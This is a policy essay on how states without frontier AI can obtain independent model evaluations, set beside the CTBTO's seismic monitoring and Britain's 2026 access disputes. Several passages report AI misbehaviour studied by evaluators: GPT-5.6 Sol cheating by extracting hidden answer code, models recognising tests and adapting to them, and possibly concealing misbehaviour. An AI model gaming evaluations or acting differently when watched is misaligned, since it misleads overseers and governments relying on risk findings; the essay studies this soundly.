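# Independent AI Evaluation for States Outside the Leading Powers

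## Why states without frontier AI depend on others for risk findings

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, safeguards and risks. Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, which makes those two countries the leading AI powers. Every other country is a non-leading state, including rich ones such as Britain.

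Some non-leading states run an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests models and develops methods for testing them. A few of these institutes have obtained pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Most countries have no assured way to do that. When they hear that a new model can or cannot break into company networks, the claim comes from a foreign company or government. They cannot check it, so they have to rely on the other party's word, a position called epistemic dependence.

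Small countries routinely accept medicines based on trials run elsewhere, but AI differs in who holds the means of checking. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that most of what a rigorous evaluation needs is held by the organisations being evaluated or by institutions in a few well-resourced countries. A government that doubts a finding about an unreleased model cannot simply pay for a second opinion, because the second laboratory would also need the developer's permission to test it.

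### One test, from the task to the finding

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI used its existing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden marker. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

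So the institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Staff gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and counted the steps it completed in each of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

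AISI's published conclusion was narrower than those numbers might suggest, because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access, but that its performance against well-defended ones remained uncertain. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. AISI did not read much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections rather than the industrial part.

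Every stage of such a test involves a choice that another tester might have made differently. Nine national governments and the European Union coordinate their work on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), founded in 2024. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells testers to begin by stating why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They then choose tasks that measure it and set a protocol for selecting items, wording prompts and scoring answers. The guidance emphasizes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, because a model on default settings may do much less than it can. AISI's token limit was a choice about elicitation. Scores were still rising as attempts approached the limit, and the institute expected a larger token budget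 to raise them further.

Scoring can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put the horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it past 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It did judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but even with its expertise and early access, it based that judgement partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

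### What each level of access lets a tester establish

The most common arrangement is query access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs but sees nothing of the model's workings. That is enough to show that a dangerous ability exists, because a successful attack proves it, and a test like The Last Ones requires no further access. Query access provides much weaker evidence that an ability is absent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the tester uses. Developers can make these tests more informative without revealing the model's internals by switching off its safety filters, supplying a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests,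 or letting testers read its written reasoning. For example, OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of the model.

Access to a model's internals lets a tester examine the computation itself. With shallower access, the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, observe some of the activity inside the network, or train the model further on chosen data to see what behaviour results. With deeper access, the tester can view and change the internal states directly. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods uncover abilities that questioning misses entirely, and so give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

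The case for looking inside developers' systems has grown stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Such models can also adapt their behaviour to the test. Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates frontier models, cautions that this could undermine assessments like those that the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 require. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. But a later model that seemed to misbehave less might only have learned to hide it better, and METR thinks that nobody can rule this out in an ordinary pre-release test without deep access to the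 developer's internal systems.

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model on their own computers, alter it, and repeat a test next year on exactly the same file. A developer can offer many of the tools for studying a model's internals through a remote interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, but it can then cut off the tester's access, which nobody can do to a tester who has the weights. METR, for example, lists its evaluations of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic as "partnership", and those of two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone may download, as "no company involvement". The weights are still only part of a company's product, which also includes the filters, instructions and tools around the model.

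A lack of time or background information limits testers as much as shallow access does. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers can usually run their existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

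### Where an excluded state takes someone's word

An excluded state has only the published result. It must first trust that the model tested is the model on the market, and versions with the same name can perform differently. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts instead of three. It also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A government that had planned its defences around the earlier publication would have relied on a success rate for The Last Ones that was half the newer one.

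A state that relies on others' findings must also trust their method. The spread between 11.3 and 270 hours is public only because METR chose to publish every version of its estimate. A less careful tester could have published one number, and no reader without access to the runs would have known that the others existed. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sensibly recommends that testers state their purpose and the kind of user they have in mind, so that readers can judge whether the measures and data suit the aim. Such disclosure lets readers criticise a test but not rerun it, so they must still take the result on trust. Testers sometimes have to rely on trust too. Charnock and colleagues report that, on an earlier occasion, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, rather than the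 results themselves.

Omissions are the hardest part of a published evaluation to check, because a ministry in a state without frontier AI cannot tell whether a paragraph was cut to keep a weapon recipe private or to spare a company embarrassment. Some omissions are plainly right. AISI describes the Canadian position as maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", meaning that testers should explain their aims and methods but withhold test material on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber dangers, along with details of how to defeat safeguards. Other omissions may follow from a contract. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood the review to concern only confidential information and says it changed no conclusions because of it. It also told readers that OpenAI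 would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

These gaps exist because, in most places, developers decide who can test their models and how much access the testers get. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since AISI is a public body that runs its own tests. The industry's own account is similar. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, presents outside assessment as a useful complement to internal work, for its member firms to use where appropriate.

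### What makes an evaluation independent

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by three conditions, all of which they treat as necessary. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement in choosing methods and interpreting results, and to publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must be able to run and repeat tests. They also need enough institutional continuity to keep assessing models over time. An evaluator can meet one condition without meeting the others. For example, a university team may be free to publish but lose its computing credits, while a well-equipped laboratory may have signed away the right to publish its results.

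Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, by what measures, and how results are scored. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. They further divide design authority into setting the rules of an evaluation and contributing tasks or languages within rules that someone else has set. They separate design from infrastructure because an evaluator often has one without the other. Kenya, for example, wrote new tasks for an international joint test in 2025, but there is no record that it ran any models itself. They judge infrastructure authority mainly by whether a provider can take the resource back, so they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the funding lasts, but free credits from a cloud company or a developer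 only in part.

The nearest thing to a common standard for independence is AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist; Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI models, founded the Forum and chairs it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to the text. As Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1, a credible independent evaluation needs

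- sufficient technical access, which means open-ended query access at the least and ideally access to internals;
- enough computing power for exploratory and repeated testing;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results;
- openness about the methods.

The standard also has rules on conflicts of interest. After several developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) added that such evaluators should not belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

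Critics have found the conflict-of-interest rules too loose. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the AI industry and many of the Forum's twelve member organisations. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It also argues that the standard does not address the influence developers gain by controlling future access, which gives an evaluator who wants to test the next model a reason to be lenient with the current one. The tone is polemical, but the point about future access does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and it applies to a government institute as much as to a non-profit.

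For excluded states, the more serious limitation of AEF-1 is that it can show a state without access what it lacks, but not how to get it. AEF-1 is a way of judging evaluations, and Adan and colleagues note that it presupposes an evaluator who already has access. They also note that organisations which already had the infrastructure did most of the drafting.

### Four remedies and how to judge them

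Proposals for closing the gap fall into four groups. Regional evaluation institutes would let neighbouring states pool money, staff and computing power in a joint testing body. Guaranteed model access would give a state a right, in law or by contract, to test frontier models, so that it did not have to rely on a developer's goodwill. A shared technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff of an international body, would do technical work for all members and give each the results. Shared or rotating assessment roles would spread the work of judging evidence among experts or laboratories from many countries, so that no single state always drafted the assessment.

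Each of these has to be judged on the same three questions. The first is whether it is feasible, given who owns the models, who would pay, and how few people know how to test them. The second is how much it would weaken security, since every additional tester is another route by which weights, attack methods or trade secrets might leak, although secure testing arrangements can reduce that risk. The third is whether it would make risk findings more acceptable to the states that now have to take them on trust. It is hard to show that it would, because a government might test a model itself and still reject an unwelcome result, or accept a finding from a trusted ally without testing anything.

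## The nuclear test ban's data centre, where every member gets the same data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and gives its members a shared technical secretariat to watch for them. Before the treaty, a government without a large seismic network or satellites of its own usually heard of a suspected foreign test from one of the nuclear powers and had little means of checking. A ministry today is in much the same position when it reads a foreign company's findings about an unreleased AI model.

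The secretariat of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna oversees the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations, and runs the International Data Centre, which turns the stations' recordings into lists of events. Every state that has signed the treaty may receive both the recordings and the lists. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 of the stations as meeting its specifications.

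### How a signal reaches a member state

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards and sends waves through the earth that seismometers can record hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The network also has underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. These stations matter because seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

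Many of the seismic stations are arrays, groups of instruments spread over several kilometres. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* that an array's sensitivity rises with the square root of the number of instruments. An array of sixteen can therefore detect a signal about a quarter as strong as the weakest a single instrument could detect, although the gain is smaller in practice.

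The stations send their recordings to Vienna in near real time. Software there compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. Another program then works out which detections at different stations came from the same source by searching for a place and time that would explain all the arrivals.

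Members first receive the results as three automatic lists. The first uses data from the primary seismic stations and the underwater stations. The software then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations, which go into the second list along with the low-frequency sound data. The third adds data that arrives late. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the timing of the lists as one, four and six hours after an event. CTBTO's *Data processing international data centre* gives two, six and twelve hours, and says that the version checked by human analysts currently follows within four to six days.

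That checked version is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which gives the time, location and magnitude of each event. The analysts do more than approve the software's findings. By Kitov's account, only about 60% of the bulletin's events start from the third automatic list, and the rest come from other procedures, including searches from scratch. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues count 760,000 reviewed events over 25 years, or roughly 80 a day.

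Nearly all of these are earthquakes, mine blasts and the like, so the centre also runs an automatic screen that sets aside events whose characteristics match natural or non-nuclear causes. The screen is conservative, and in the 25-year statistics of Villagrán, Mialle and Graham it removed only 32% of events. It skipped another 35% because they were below magnitude 3.5, and had too little data on 19%. The remaining 14% stayed on the list, which means only that the screen could not rule them out as possible nuclear explosions.

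Each government chooses an institution, often its seismological institute, to receive the material as its National Data Centre. Norway's is NORSAR, a research foundation that operates several stations on Norwegian territory and exchanges data with foreign institutions. As NORSAR's *Seismic bulletins* describes, it also publishes its own event lists, including an automatic one for northern Europe that runs about an hour behind real time. A country with fewer resources can install "NDC in a box", a free software package from the CTBTO. The package's program for analysing radionuclide measurements is the same version that the Vienna centre uses, so a member can repeat the centre's analysis as well as read the result.

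### Why the centre does not say whether a test took place

Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law copy) gives all parties an "equal right of verification", whatever their technical and financial capabilities. It requires the secretariat to make raw and processed data available to all of them, and to provide "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". A small state is therefore entitled to the original recordings, not just a summary chosen by the secretariat.

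The centre can report where and when an event happened, its magnitude, and whether it looked like an earthquake, but governments decide whether it was a nuclear test. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which sets out the centre's functions, final judgements about the nature of an event remain "the responsibility of States Parties".

There are good reasons for that division. Calling an event a test accuses a state of breaking a treaty, and a secretariat that made such accusations would soon be in conflict with the members that pay for it and host its stations. The judgement may also depend on satellite pictures or intercepted messages that no government would give to an international body. The treaty allows states to use such national sources alongside the common data. Even an on-site inspection, which would be the most direct way to settle a dispute, requires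 a political decision by the organisation's executive council, where at least 30 of the 51 members must vote for it.

The arrangement disadvantages states that have the data but nobody to interpret it. To help these states, the protocol lets any party ask the centre for expert analysis of a particular event at no charge, within reason. The centre is still building the software for that service.

Members also have a say in how the centre analyses data. In 2025 the staff wanted to adopt NET-VISA, a program based on machine learning, to replace the older one that groups detections into events, but they could not make the switch on their own. A group of experts reviewed the plan, and Working Group B, the committee in which member states deal with verification, then accepted NET-VISA's output as the starting point for the human analysts. In the terms Adan and colleagues apply to AI evaluation,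 the members collectively hold design authority over the system.

Members do not all have the same expertise in the centre's software, because much of it comes from a few rich members. The United States donated the program on which the centre is basing its new processing system, Norway supplied an interface for monitoring detection thresholds, and CTBTO (2025) credits France's atomic energy commission with a tool that checks the quality of station data. Experts from 25 National Data Centres tested the American interface for analysts. Such testing gives other countries a chance to find faults, but a country with no specialists can contribute little to it.

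### What the system costs and who uses it

The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the organisation's 2025 budget at $139.31 million and its staff at 340 people from 92 countries. Since 1997 the organisation has had the equivalent of about $3.1 billion, some 80% of it for verification. The treaty divides the costs by the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership, so a country's share depends mainly on its national income. A very poor country at the scale's minimum rate of 0.001% would owe about $1,400 for 2025. The United States, at the maximum rate of 22%, would owe about $30 million and be entitled to the same recordings.

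Not every signatory uses the data it is entitled to. Around 2,000 people in 153 states have authorised accounts, but the other 34 of the 187 signatories have no access, almost three decades after the treaty opened for signature. The CTBTO acknowledges that some of the 153 make limited use of what they receive. It has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators since 1999, and in 2022 it began the National Data Centres for All programme. By the end of 2025, 13 states had created or reactivated their accounts under that programme, 17 had established or re-established a data centre, and 19 had received equipment. That some centres had to be re-established suggests that a centre can lapse when its trained staff leave or its equipment fails.

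Stations have the same problem. The organisation pays to run the primary seismic stations, but host countries must maintain the auxiliary ones, which many developing countries have struggled to do. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan helped maintain auxiliary stations that year. That help is voluntary, and members agreed to hold the regular budget flat in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. The *EU statement* from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, expresses concern about the effect on network maintenance.

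### A treaty that is not in force

This system is provisional. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* lists the nine that have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Until the treaty takes effect, a Preparatory Commission of the signatories runs the stations and distributes the data, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection.

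India's absence is the most instructive for other non-leading states. India blocked consensus on the text in 1996 and then voted against it in the United Nations, joined only by Bhutan and Libya, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). It objected that the treaty did not bind the existing nuclear powers to disarm by any date, and it resented being on the list of states whose ratification was compulsory. Equal access to data did not resolve either complaint. A government that considers the treaty's terms unfair has little reason to join just to get the seismic data, and as a non-signatory India has no right to receive that data from Vienna.

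### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a small seismic event, of about magnitude 3.5, near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials had noticed activity at the site that month, and some suspected a secret test. The suspicion reached the press at the end of August. The United States asked Russia to explain, and Russia said the event was an earthquake.

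Independent seismologists, among them Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University, examined the recordings and agreed with Russia. The event had occurred under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. Its shear waves were strong compared with those from earlier explosions on Novaya Zemlya, and a smaller event followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. Strong shear waves also pointed to an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) explains this difference for lay readers. The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence and announced in November that the event had not been nuclear.

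The Vienna centre had not yet begun to distribute data; it started on 21 February 2000, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre marks the 100,000th event*. A prototype centre in Virginia was already processing signals, though, and researchers could get recordings from stations in the Nordic countries. The critics could correct the accusation because they had the same kind of evidence as the accuser. But they were specialists at well-funded institutions in rich countries, and the accuser was willing to be corrected. A ministry in a poorer state would still have had to choose which foreign experts to believe.

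### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

North Korea's nuclear tests show how well the system can work. When the country carried out its first test, on 9 October 2006, 22 of the network's stations contributed to the centre's estimate of its location. For the sixth and largest, on 3 September 2017, 189 did. The CTBTO attributes the increase both to the larger network and to the strength of the explosion, which registered magnitude 6.07, against 4.08 for the first. With data from more stations, the centre could narrow the probable location of the sixth test to an area of 109 square kilometres, compared with 880 for the first.

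Signatories received the recordings in near real time and the reviewed results within the agreed deadlines, and the organisation held briefings to discuss them. Analysts later detected more than 50 aftershocks in the test area, the last in late 2023. A government in Africa or Latin America could follow the event from the same recordings as the United States or China, if it had an account and someone who could read them.

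But these were easy cases politically, since North Korea announced every test and hardly anyone doubted it. Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, cites the detection of all six declared tests this century as evidence that the system works. This is strong evidence for explosions of this size, but weaker evidence for cases where the signal is faint and the suspected state denies testing.

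### Lop Nur, June 2020

Such a case arose on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said that China had hidden the tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the claim groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately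 before accusing China.

The CTBTO responded on the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Five days later, in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the lack of a detection as a refutation of the American claim. Floyd's statement did not refute the claim, because the network could have missed a test that was small enough or well enough hidden.

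On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details that others could check. He put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded it. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's network. The recording had therefore been in the common archive for more than five years.

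Now that it had a precise time to check, the CTBTO could report more. In a second statement, on the same day as Yeaw's talk, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, in that area. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. The coordinates he gave are some 60 kilometres apart, though that distance may reflect the difficulty of locating faint signals more than where the events took place. The second statement removed much of the support that China had found in the first, but it offered little support to the United States.

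Outside experts did not reach a conclusion either. NORSAR also found the signal, and its strong compressional waves would fit an explosion. But Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and an earthquake remained possible. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American research institute CSIS, found no conclusive evidence either way in images of the site.

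Kitov went back to the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June, apparently without knowing the time that Yeaw had announced. He used a more sensitive method that searches for signals resembling those of known events in the same area. It produced 30 possible events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin had only one. Most fell in working hours and in places with a history of activity, which suggests mining and other industry. The event in the bulletin, of magnitude 3.87, was hundreds of kilometres from the test site, and Kitov considered it too strong to mistake for a hidden test. No analyst had confirmed the 30 automatic results, so they do not identify a test, but they show how much happens below about magnitude 4, the level above which Kitov estimates the bulletin is complete for the region.

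Decoupling makes the uncertainty much larger. Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT if the device had been in direct contact with the rock. According to a 2012 US National Academies report cited by Liang, a cavity in hard rock, the kind of rock in which China has tested at Lop Nur, could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An apparent yield of 10 tons might then mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons, and an apparent 30 tons might mean 600 to 1,200. The same recording is compatible with a natural tremor, a very small test or a test of about a kiloton.

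An on-site inspection might have narrowed this down, but the treaty would have had to be in force. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the US government set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links the experiment to the type of testing that Washington accuses China of. The treaty's members can therefore check for themselves when an explosion is large enough for the network to identify, but for smaller ones they must rely on the word of a state that has better sources and an interest in the answer. In 2026, the common data let them see that the public evidence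 proved neither the American claim nor the Chinese denial.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A similar centre for AI, which would collect test results on frontier models and send them to every member, would have difficulty collecting the results. China could not stop a seismometer in Kazakhstan from recording its nuclear tests. A closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights, emits no comparable signal, and before its release outsiders can test it only if the company lets them.

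Outsiders can detect some signs of AI development. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and power consumption and chip purchases suggest how much computing power a company has. These signs could show that someone is probably training a very large model, but not whether the model can take over a company network. After release, outsiders can test the model as ordinary customers, subject to the developer's filters and terms of use, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

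The test-ban network depends on permission too, since its stations stand on the territory of states that could switch them off. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile test range in northern Russia, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for a time. But a country cannot switch off its neighbours' stations, and the gap in its own data attracts attention. A developer that withdraws access to an unreleased model can shut out every outside tester at once, leaving no equivalent of a neighbour's station to keep collecting data.

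AI evaluations also produce a different kind of evidence from seismometers. A seismometer records ground motion whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and analysts can return to the recording years later with better methods, as Kitov did. An AI evaluation records only how the model handled the tasks the tester chose. If the tester gave the model too few attempts, or never tried the right kind of attack, the missed behaviour will not be in the archive. A member that wanted to ask a new question would need the model again, and the developer might have changed or retired it. Equal access to the transcripts would therefore leave the excluded states dependent on whoever designed the test, unless they had helped to design it.

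AI also has no agreed equivalent of a nuclear explosion. The parties to the test ban understand it to prohibit any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small, so they know what they are looking for, although they may disagree about whether one took place. For AI, even the measurement is open to dispute, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and no treaty specifies which result should worry a government. Leaving the final judgement to states would be harder for AI, because they would first have to agree on what they were judging.

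Several parts of the arrangement could still carry over. A secretariat could publish full test records without declaring a model safe or dangerous, much as the Vienna centre reports events without calling them tests. Members could approve its methods in committee and contribute to its budget according to national income. The secretariat could give them the software to repeat an analysis and train their staff to use it. It would have to withhold more than the CTBTO does, because the transcript of a successful cyberattack, unlike a recording of an earthquake, may show readers how to cause harm. Developers would also have to be obliged to give testers access, an obligation the test-ban treaty never had to create.

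## American control over foreign testing and Britain's interrupted access in 2026

American companies voluntarily gave Britain access to their unreleased models. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access for safety research. That November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. Neither promise was legally binding. Also in November, Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

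### What voluntary access gave Britain

The government had announced an initial £100 million for the task force that became the institute. AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and an opinion article from CEPA, an American think tank, says these hires helped the companies trust it. According to the article, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

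In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, in configurations not offered to the public, along with internal security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers that detect harmful requests, while trying to get round the safeguards and classifiers. Anthropic changed its defences in response. AISI later tested pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no case in which either model did so unprompted.

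The timing of access matters as much as its depth. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. A tester who gets access only after the launch may find the same flaws, but the public will already be using the model.

The institute publishes results for named models, a software platform called Inspect for running tests, and a regular report on trends. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the first trends report, states that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. The institute also cannot block a model's release. It sometimes withholds basic facts, such as who developed DERWENT, a code-named model whose results appear in its December 2026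 findings. A foreign ministry reading those results cannot tell whether the institute or the developer wanted the developer's name left out.

### From Mythos Preview to the June export ban

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (McCann, 2026) names Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business among the participants. According to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and it published its evaluation within a week.

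Other governments had to work from that publication. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about Mythos, and Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it serious enough to deserve every finance minister's attention. Officials who relied on secondhand accounts of the evaluation could be misled about the risk. CEPA's article describes it as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, but AISI had concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, and at that point the model had failed the industrial-control test.

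On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company said it would have to switch off both models for all customers to comply. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a review of national security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next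 day.

The 18-day ban showed that the US government could cut off every foreign user of a model at once, including an allied government, and that a company would shut down its business to obey.

While the ban was in force, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. For those partners, this would be better than a ban that applied to allies and rivals alike. But the United States would in practice decide which states qualified, presumably by political closeness. A country with fragile banks and a poorly defended power grid might have more reason than most to know what a new model can do, but still not qualify.

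China made a competing offer on the day the summit ended. Its top diplomat, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited all countries to join. Such an organisation might give poorer states easier access to Chinese models, but it would not help them check claims about American models.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to choose which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill can treat a request much like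 an order.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

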